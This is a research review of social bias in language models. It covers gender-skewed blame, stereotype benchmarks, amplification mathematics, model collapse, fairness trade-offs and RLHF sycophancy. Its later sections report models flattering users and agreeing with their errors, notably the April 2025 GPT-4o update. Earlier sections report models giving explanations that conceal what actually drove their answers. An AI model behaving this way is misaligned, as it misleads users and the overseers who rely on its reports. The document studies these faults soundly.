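When chatbots give advice about quarrels, their bias tends to disadvantage men. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a test with 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has behaved badly. Several language models wrote the scenarios without specifying anyone's gender, and other models checked them for hidden clues to gender. The researchers then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" and gave each version to ten models. One of the ten, Gemini 3 Pro, also rated how every answer, including its own, treated the narrator. The table shows how much five of the ten models blamed the narrator, on a scale from 0 to 100.

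| Model | Man, intimate conflict | Woman, intimate conflict | Man, public conflict | Woman, public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |

All ten models blamed men more than women in both settings, by an average of about 23 points in intimate conflicts and 6 points in public ones. Women also received more sympathy and more explanations for their behaviour. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the evaluator, 97.5% of the gaps kept the same direction. Three human judges compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender and mostly agreed with the evaluator.

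The gap for full blame was largest for invasions of privacy, at 26 points, and smallest for minor violence, at about 19. One could defend a difference in cases of violence because a man is on average stronger than his female partner, but strength has little to do with invasions of privacy such as reading someone's messages.

*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out a flaw in the intimate scenarios. When the narrator changes from a man to a woman, the partner also changes from a woman to a man. The models could therefore be harsh towards men, protective of women, or both.

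Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, measured the effects of the narrator's gender and the other person's gender separately. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in all four combinations of genders. Four models then judged each version. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of blaming the narrator by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. The models were therefore somewhat lenient towards female narrators, but much more protective of women on the other side of the dispute.

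A ninefold increase in the odds doesn't change the verdict in a clear case, because odds of 1 in 1,000 become only 9 in 1,000. GPT-5 mini, which had the 9.2-fold increase, changed its verdict in 10.7% of 45,065 comparisons. Of these changes, 3,502 favoured women and 1,326 favoured men, a net shift of 4.8% of all comparisons. Half the comparisons varied the other person's gender, so changing that gender can have raised the rate of blame by at most about 10 percentage points.

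When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same text five times, 7% to 10% of its verdicts differed from its most common verdict. Random variation could therefore explain about as many changes as they observed between paired texts, but it should favour men as often as women. Instead, 73% of GPT-5 mini's changes favoured women, and this imbalance is the evidence of bias.

Other studies have found weaker effects. Popular AI cites one in which models assigned men only 0.16 points more fault on a 0-to-7 scale, and another in which three of ten models showed no variation across the relevant conditions. The tendency to favour women in such disputes is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the model and the scenario.

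### The BBQ questions and stories in ten languages

Developers more often check for social bias with a standard question set called BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its roughly 58,000 questions come in matched versions. An ambiguous question might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then ask who was struggling with the app. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds a sentence that settles the matter, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it. The bias score for ambiguous questions is

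s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1)

Suppose a model gets 90% of the ambiguous questions right, and 80% of its wrong answers follow the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.06, where 0 means no lean toward or against the stereotype.

BBQ no longer separates the leading text models. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus and describes the test as saturated by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. At 99.7% accuracy on ambiguous questions, the bias score is at most 0.003 from zero, even if every error follows a stereotype.

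The questions can still reveal failures in weaker systems. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) used them to test two open speech models. With American voices, Qwen2-Audio was right on only 13.3% of the ambiguous questions about gender identity, and LLaMA-Omni on 25.4%. The same study shows why accuracy on ambiguous questions is not enough to establish fairness. On questions that combined race and social class, LLaMA-Omni scored 99.7% when the answer was unknown but 38.9% when the text supplied it. It had probably chosen "unknown" too readily, which looks like fairness on the ambiguous half of the test.

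The British government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, still lists BBQ among the checks for medium-risk uses and warns that open-ended answers show more bias than multiple choice. Le Jeune and colleagues built StereoTales to examine such answers. They gave each model one fact about a character, such as a high income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model then wrote a story of about 200 words and made up the character's other details. With 79 facts and 36 situations, each of the 23 models wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, about 650,000 in all.

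This is a looser design than a résumé test, because whole stories vary and not just one decision. The researchers looked for pairs of characteristics that occurred together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 1% of all characters are Jewish but 3% of high-income characters are, the lift is 3. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, then surveyed 247 people in Britain, who judged about 15% of them to be harmful stereotypes. Every model produced harmful stereotypes, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Ten of the 23 models linked high incomes with being Jewish, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts.

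About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. For example, the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries, so an English-only test would miss it. The ratings are similarly limited because British participants judged associations from stories in Hindi and Arabic. A lift of 3 can also describe a rare event. In the invented example, 97% of the rich characters are not Jewish, so one reader is unlikely to notice a pattern that is obvious across thousands of stories.

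### User names in ordinary chats

In October 2024 OpenAI published a study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers to ordinary requests. The researchers changed only the name the system had stored for the user and had a language model compare the answers. Names made no difference to the overall quality of the answers. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 1 in 1,000 cases on average and in up to about 1 in 100 for the worst combination of task and older model. They were most common when the user asked for a story.

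These rates are much lower than the gaps in constructed tests, partly because the study counted only stereotypes, and a GAMA-Bench answer can blame a man more without containing one. Names also have little chance to affect the answers to ordinary requests, such as a question about a spreadsheet formula, whereas dialect was the only cue available in Hofmann's trials. The low rates suggest that names rarely cause harm in everyday use, but they do not cover hiring or other uses where a small bias could keep someone from getting a job.

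A newer study, *It's How You Ask* (Field, 2026), suggests that names may be the wrong marker of gender to test. It compared the effect of names with that of wording more common among women, such as hedges ("perhaps"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I". Across four models and three types of workplace document, this wording led to shorter, simpler and less formal replies, while signing the request with a woman's or a man's name had no effect. Users would find the effect of wording harder to avoid, since leaving out a name is much easier than changing how one writes. Some of this effect may be imitation, because a tentative request can invite an informal reply, but it persisted after Field controlled for the complexity of the request and for features carried over into the reply.

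### Why the results point in different directions

The form of the question explains part of the disagreement. The models Rozado tested favoured women when choosing between two CVs, but the difference was negligible when they rated each CV alone. If a model scores two equal candidates 7.01 and 7.00, the ratings look the same, but the first candidate wins every direct choice. Most of the models also tended to pick whichever CV came first, so researchers have to test both orders. Similarly, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of tweets on 12 traits and showed more dialect bias when they saw tweets in both dialects together. A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than one who asks for separate scores.

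The wording of a prompt can also change the result. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that models that had seemed neutral favored black and female applicants when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. In StereoTales, telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Naming the group has less predictable effects. The newer models that Hofmann tested described African Americans favourably when the question mentioned them, but described people who wrote in the dialect unfavourably when it didn't. This fits the idea that training had reduced negative statements about race when the topic was explicit. But in the German study that DW described, bias grew when the researchers told the models that the text was in dialect. Developers may have trained the models to avoid bias about race but not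 about regional speech, though neither study tested that explanation.

Measured bias also varies with the stage of training. Si and colleagues compared versions of the small Qwen3-4B model and found that those trained to follow instructions often punished men more than the base model did. This does not prove that the bias began at that stage, because a base model's answers are less structured and harder to compare. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that differences in how well models handle dialects accumulated at every step, from splitting text into tokens to producing an answer. Two models can therefore differ in their bias even if they learned from similar text.

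### Whether written reasoning reveals the bias

A model's written reasoning may not reveal the influence of a name or dialect. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added weak evidence to ambiguous BBQ questions and then swapped which person it pointed to. Suppose the question is whether an old man or a young man forgot an appointment, and one of them was seen checking his diary twice. A model that relies on the evidence should change its answer when the other man is the one checking his diary. The models often chose the stereotyped person both times, and their explanations cited whichever detail supported that choice without mentioning the stereotype.

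In another part of the study, the researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, for example by suggesting one in the question. They reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the nudge, and only one mentioned it. Reasoning models acknowledge such influences more often, but still not reliably. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These hints were not group markers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a model would acknowledge that a name had influenced its answer.

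In one of the Reddit disputes, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the rent and debt. GPT-5 mini judged his concern about cost reasonable and cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but when the partner was a girlfriend, it faulted him for putting pressure on her career decisions. The verdicts of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B also changed. Either of GPT-5 mini's explanations would satisfy most readers, though both are incomplete. Neither gives the partner's gender as a reason, so readers can see the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

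Si and colleagues found that "thinking" versions of models, which reason for longer, did not consistently narrow the gap between men and women either, and sometimes widened it.

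## Theory of why prediction reproduces and enlarges skews

Some of the biases that researchers measure in trained models follow from how networks learn, and can be derived with simple arithmetic. Each derivation applies only to the networks and uses that meet its assumptions.

### Why a good predictor copies the frequencies in its text

Suppose that in some corpus the phrase "the nurse said that" comes before "she" 70% of the time and before "he" 30% of the time. A model gives "she" a probability q and "he" a probability 1 − q. Its average loss at this point in the text, the cross-entropy, is

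loss(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.693 if the model gives both pronouns an equal chance (q = 0.5), 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, so pretraining pushes the model towards the split in the corpus.

The same holds for any number of options. If p stands for the frequencies in the text and q for the model's probabilities,

cross-entropy = H(p) + D(p‖q)

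H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, which the model cannot change. D(p‖q), the relative entropy, measures the mismatch between model and text and is zero only when the two match exactly. Resnik (2025) points out in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that the field defines a good language model as one that keeps this mismatch small. Copying the skews in human text is therefore part of doing the task well.

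The derivation assumes unlimited text, a network flexible enough to fit it and training that finds the lowest loss. Real models only approximate these conditions, and where examples are scarce, their predictions depend more on their inductive bias. The result also holds separately for each context. After "Tom, the nurse, said that", a good model will give "he" nearly all the probability, so a skew matters most when the context doesn't determine the answer.

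Frequencies in text also differ from frequencies in the world. Writers may mention a nurse's sex more often when it is unusual, and may repeat a falsehood about a minority far more often than they correct it. A model that matches its corpus perfectly will reproduce both distortions.

If models reproduce the stereotypes in their training text, models from different companies should share many of them, because the companies collect much of the same web text. Le Jeune and colleagues found that a quarter of the harmful associations in the stories they analyzed appeared in at least half of the 23 models, which came from ten providers. This fits the theory, although similar later training could also have made the models alike.

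### Why choosing the likeliest answer enlarges a skew

If 70% of the relevant sentences in a corpus use "she", a model that matched the corpus would give "she" a probability of 70%. The system can still amplify this skew when it turns probabilities into an answer. Sampling at random according to the probabilities would produce "she" in about 70 of 100 sentences, while always picking the most likely word would produce it in all 100.

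If 70% of nurses are women, a model that always picks the likeliest word is right 70% of the time, whereas one that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. But the more accurate model is wrong for every male nurse and right for every female one.

Language models usually work somewhere between these extremes, with a setting called temperature, T, that changes each probability as follows:

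new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the split stays at 70/30. It becomes about 84/16 at T = 0.5 and 94/6 at T = 0.3, and it approaches 100/0 as T approaches zero.

Amplification also depends on how much the input reveals. Suppose a program labels the sex of nurses in photographs, and 70% of the nurses are women. If it can identify the nurse's sex in 80% of the photographs and labels the rest "woman", it will report 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76% women. Clearer photographs would shrink the excess even if the training data stayed the same.

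In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured amplification in a program that identifies the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. A neural network extracted features from each image, and a statistical model then chose the combination of labels with the highest score. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in 16% of the program's predictions for new photographs.

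Across 212 activities, the skew towards the more common sex grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already had more than 70% of the roles. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40.2% to 12.2%, while their share of "tuning" rose from 87.8% to 100%. In a second task, recognising 66 kinds of object in pictures of people, the skew grew by an average of 3.6 points.

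Although the skew grew on average, only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues compared predictions for new photographs with the training photographs, assuming that both sets had the same mix of men and women. Some of the changes for individual activities could therefore come from differences between the two sets.

A further test supports the idea that the way the model chose labels caused some of the amplification. Zhao and colleagues kept the trained model unchanged but constrained its choice of labels so that men's share of each activity stayed, where possible, within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. They suspected that some of the remaining amplification came from the image features, which the constraint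 could not change.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examined what happens when a model's outputs return to the training data. Gender bias grew significantly in the same kind of photograph-labelling task. Toxicity and repetition grew in language models, but the models were much more stable when they drew words at random than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole passage. The paper also found, by theoretical analysis, that these loops are more stable when the model is better calibrated and when people supply more of the labels.

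### What models lose by learning from other models

Developers collect new training text from a web that now contains a lot of model output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that each learn from the output of the one before. They described a process they called model collapse, in which models first lose rare cases and later produce output that varies little and barely resembles the original data.

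The simplest version of their argument assumes a model that copies frequencies perfectly. It generates M passages, and the next model learns from those passages alone. A feature that occurs in a fraction q of passages will be missing from all of them with probability

P(missing) = (1 − q)^M

If one passage in 1,000 is in a particular dialect and a model writes 1,000 passages to train the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of them will be in that dialect. The dialect then cannot come back, because it is missing from the data that later models train on.

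When each model in a chain is trained on random samples of the previous model's output, only one option eventually survives. If the original data refers to nurses as "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% of the time, the chain has a 70% chance of ending with every nurse as "she" and a 30% chance of ending with every nurse as "he". Random sampling therefore does not favour the majority on average. Real networks add further error because they may be unable to represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

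Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, training each generation on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the models became only slightly worse. The experiment does not isolate the effect of recursion because the models generated their text with beam search, which favours likely passages.

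Shumailov and colleagues note that rare cases are often the ones relevant to marginalised groups. Whether real models will lose these cases depends on what happens to the older data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that new text accumulates alongside the old web rather than replacing it. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it.

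They also proved a result for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let e be the error that the first generation adds. With replacement, the added error after n generations is ne. With accumulation, generation i adds only about e/i², because its output is a shrinking part of the data:

e(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6)e ≈ 1.64e

After ten generations, the added error is 10e in one case and about 1.55e in the other.

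But a limit on average error does not protect rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on faces and let the data accumulate, the generated faces still varied by gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an overlapping team, identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. It similarly judges that a catastrophic loss of quality is unlikely but that some rare data will be lost.

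How long collapse takes depends on how it is defined. In the simple copying model, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of generations before only one option survives is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. For text on the scale of the web, they estimate that total collapse would begin only after trillions of generations, but the dialect in the example above could vanish in the first.

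*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proved that mixing in real data does not generally solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. That result concerns whether synthetic data keeps a model from becoming as good as real data would make it, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether the error grows without limit. Both results can be true, since an error can stay bounded and never go away. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

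The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in a single round of training, most of the benefits came from rephrased web text, while textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concluded that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced the data drew only on stable sources.

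Most of these studies measure general quality, which can improve while social bias gets worse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic versions of a dataset of short professional biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened while perplexity improved, and they widened most when models trained on their own output.

Counting how often a group appears may not reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image generators on clothing pictures, mixing fresh real images with generated ones, some altered with noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Images of other items were now being classified as bags,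 while actual bags had lost their usual look. A language model could mention a minority as often as before but describe it less accurately, although nobody has shown this by the same method.

### When two standards of fairness cannot both hold

Even a predictor that reproduces no falsehoods may be unable to satisfy everyone's idea of fairness. The proof came out of the dispute over COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending. COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants, but its defenders replied that a high score meant about the same for both groups.

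Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, showed that such standards conflict. Chouldechova's version concerns yes-or-no predictions. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag. The false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, is then

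false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, each with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
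| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. If the designers lowered group A's false-positive rate to match group B's 5% and kept the precision at 0.8, they could flag only 100 of group A's 500 reoffenders, so the miss rate would rise to 80%. They could instead raise group B's false-positive rate to group A's 20% by flagging 160 non-reoffenders, but then only half of the flags in group B would be correct.

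Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. If two groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated within each group must have different averages for the two groups' reoffenders, for their non-reoffenders, or for both.

The arithmetic is correct, but it takes the base rates as given. Records usually show who was arrested, not who committed a crime. If police watch group A more closely, part of the difference between 50% and 20% comes from policing, and a model that is equally precise for both groups on those records may not be equally accurate about what people did. The conflict also arises only where each prediction has a right answer. It applies to a language model that screens job applicants or defendants, but not to one writing a story about a nurse.

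### Resnik's argument that the problem lies in the design

Resnik argues that harmful bias is inevitable in large language models as developers now build them. Developers train a model to match human text as closely as possible, and people's prejudices shape what they write, so the model learns those prejudices too. It cannot use frequencies to distinguish patterns that are part of a word's meaning from harmless facts or from patterns that would be wrong to act on. Later training adjusts the model without rebuilding it, so the harmful patterns remain.

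His main example is the word "nurse". A nurse works in healthcare by definition. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to use. A nurse is also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a party guest would be wrong to infer from this that the women in dresses are more likely than the men in suits to be nurses. In text, "nurse" simply appears often near both "hospital" and "she".

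Resnik also tries to define harmful bias mathematically. He compares a system's outputs when it uses everything in the input with its outputs when it leaves out whatever it would be wrong to use, such as race. He then takes the inverse of the relative entropy between the two. Taking the inverse is a mistake, because a system that ignored race completely would have a relative entropy of zero and so an infinite bias. Without the inverse, the formula is sensible and close to what a paired-input test measures. The rest of his argument does not depend on the formula.

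The mathematics of cross-entropy and the results of association tests strongly support the claims that models match their text and pick up its prejudices. The claim that frequencies contain no basis for telling a definition from a stereotype is much weaker, because text also includes stories about male nurses, complaints from female doctors whom patients took for nurses, and court rulings on discrimination. A model that represents the difference between definitions and stereotypes will predict such text better. Resnik accepts that models learn grammar without being rewarded for it separately, and by the same reasoning they could learn this distinction.

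Resnik concedes that a model can describe the distinction and that he has not proved that models fail to represent it. But he does not accept a model's answers as evidence that it represents the distinction, because the models Hofmann tested described African Americans favorably and still rated their dialect lower. Those results show that a model can state a norm without applying it, which is a serious fault, but they do not show that the model has no basis for the distinction.

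Feedback training changes the objective, so it could break the link between matching text and harmful bias. Resnik's reply is that the penalty for moving too far from the original model protects the bad patterns along with the good ones. The standard objective has a known best solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If "she" starts at 70% and "he" at 30%, a reward for "he" that is higher by 0.85β makes them equally likely. A reward that is higher by 2β overshoots, raising "he" to 76%. Developers can therefore correct a known skew despite the penalty, as long as they set the reward well.

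Finding the skews is the harder problem, because they appear only across many stories, and a rater who sees one story about a female nurse has no reason to object to it. Resnik adds that raters disagree, that their instructions are vague and that norms change. He also cites an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code and found that they gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Resnik takes this as evidence of how little anyone understands the effects of later training. The experiment also shows that later training can change behaviour far beyond its examples, which counts against the idea that its effects are only superficial.

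Reasoning before answering can also keep bias in text from producing a biased answer, but the mixed results of Apsel and Jones and of Si and colleagues show that it does not do so reliably.

Resnik's conclusion assumes that general-purpose models learn only from a huge, unselected mass of human text, and he says it could change if models do. Many models in 2026 also learn from images, selected or synthetic text, and automatically checked tasks. Images alone would not supply the missing norm, because women also did most of the cooking in Zhao's photographs. Selecting text carefully is more promising because it can change the frequencies.

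Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says* (2025) reports Resnik's suggestion that learning methods should give meaning and factuality a privileged status. That would help a model learn that being a woman is not part of being a nurse. But it would not distinguish the association of nurses with blue uniforms from their association with dresses, because both are facts about nurses and neither is part of the meaning of "nurse". Resnik also wants models to represent norms, but he does not say how.

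Readers of a preprint discussed it in the comments on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a June 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log. One reader, Philip Taylor, asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if statistics supported it. Resnik answered with the example of a bank that refuses a loan only because the applicant's group defaults more often. The bank treats the group as the only thing that matters, using P(default | group) when it could use P(default | group, income, debts, history).

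This answer works against crude stereotyping, but a network usually receives the other facts too. If group membership still improves the prediction after the network accounts for them, a bank may have legal and moral reasons not to use group membership, but those reasons are not statistical. Resnik is still right on the narrower point that frequencies alone cannot settle which patterns a system ought to use.

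Another reader, Andrew Usher, asked how models that are only as biased as the average person could add to society's bias. In the published paper, Resnik replies that people have long experience of recognising and countering human prejudice but little experience of doing so with models. A stronger reply may be that models can amplify bias, because a model that favours the most likely answer can be more skewed than the people it learned from.

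*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) objects to the word "bias", arguing that a language model used for cultural work has no clear neutral point to deviate from. Resnik sympathises with the view that nobody is neutral, but wants developers to state and defend their norms. He also found it surprisingly hard to locate systematic studies of real-world harm from biased language models. His argument suggests that pretraining will probably produce harmful bias unless someone intervenes, but it does not prove that the bias is inevitable or show how much damage it does.

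### Which arguments apply beyond language models

The argument that prediction reproduces skews applies to any learner that minimises cross-entropy or squared error on human records, including the loan network of the 1980s. Amplification can occur in any system that must give one answer when the evidence is unclear, as happened with Zhao's photographs. The conflict between fairness standards applies equally to a human parole board and a neural network.

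Recursive loss affects both image and text generators, but only if their output returns to the training data. The loan network's decisions could also distort later records, even though it generated no text or images, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Resnik's argument is the most specific to language models. A loan network could not distinguish fair patterns from unfair ones either, but it had about 20 inputs, which a person could read and question. Only a system that learns from language can conflate what a word means with what people tend to say about it, and this error spreads to uses its developers never listed only if the system is general-purpose.

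## Slants added by training on human approval

Feedback training, which early networks did not have, adjusts a language model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters consistently prefer something other than truth, such as agreement with the user, a chatbot can learn that preference. The best way to check is to compare the same model before and after this training.

### How a small preference among raters becomes a habit

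Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. For example, if a user writes that Sydney is surely the capital of Australia, a sycophantic chatbot might agree instead of saying that the capital is Canberra.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how ratings can encourage it. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers usually fit the scores to raters' choices between two answers with the Bradley-Terry formula:

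P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score has to be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the ideal case, feedback training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), as the previous section explained, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. The odds of agreeing rather than correcting therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.2/β). For a model that agreed with such mistakes 20% of the time before this training, the results are:

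| β | Factor by which the odds grow | How often the model now agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Training on ratings from people who were almost evenly split can produce a model that nearly always agrees, even when the reward model has learned their preference exactly.

This mechanism can't make a model agree with mistakes if it never does so already, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Training can also reduce agreement even when a majority of raters favor it, because the scores depend on how strong each preference is. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in each of nine comparisons but only 1% in a tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so training would make the model agree less often.

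Developers often check their raters by looking for those who disagree with the others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which this check cannot remove.

### Evidence that raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots trained with human feedback and found sycophancy in all of them, across four kinds of writing task. They also analysed existing ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

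Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. Feedback training can therefore make a model more sycophantic or more truthful, depending on the question.

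Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they have not tested this.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy involved training on users' ratings of the answers they received. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

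OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, including changes to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the update's sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and the automatic tests gave good results, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so that decision could not correct the slant from training.

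OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it rests on the company's judgement. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found a possible cause in the model's hidden instructions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's published rules for its models.

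### What agreement does to users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how sycophantic replies affect people in a quarrel. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's reply. Compared with replies that challenged them, sycophantic replies raised their belief that they were right by about 2 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.5 points. In another, participants discussed one of their own real conflicts with a chatbot, and the effects were smaller, at about 1 point and 0.5 points.

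In the first experiment, participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 0.6 points higher for quality and were about 0.8 points more willing to use the chatbot again. Both differences shrank to about 0.2 points when the chatbot wrote in a more human style. Training a model on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to make peace. The experiments measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they later did.

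*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which sycophantic models misled beginners solving problems, and made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

### Sycophancy before and after feedback training

Yang and colleagues doubt that feedback training is the main cause. They studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured how often it took the user's side on politics, philosophy or AI research, where 50% would mean no lean. A third measured flattering or evasive personal advice. The table gives the three models' average scores in per cent.

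| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After feedback training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Takes the user's side | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flatters or evades in advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the increase in the last two tests came before feedback training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, siding with the user increased most, by 11.7 points, in a stage after feedback training that consisted mainly of mathematics and programming tasks. Yang and colleagues point to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in that stage as in feedback training.

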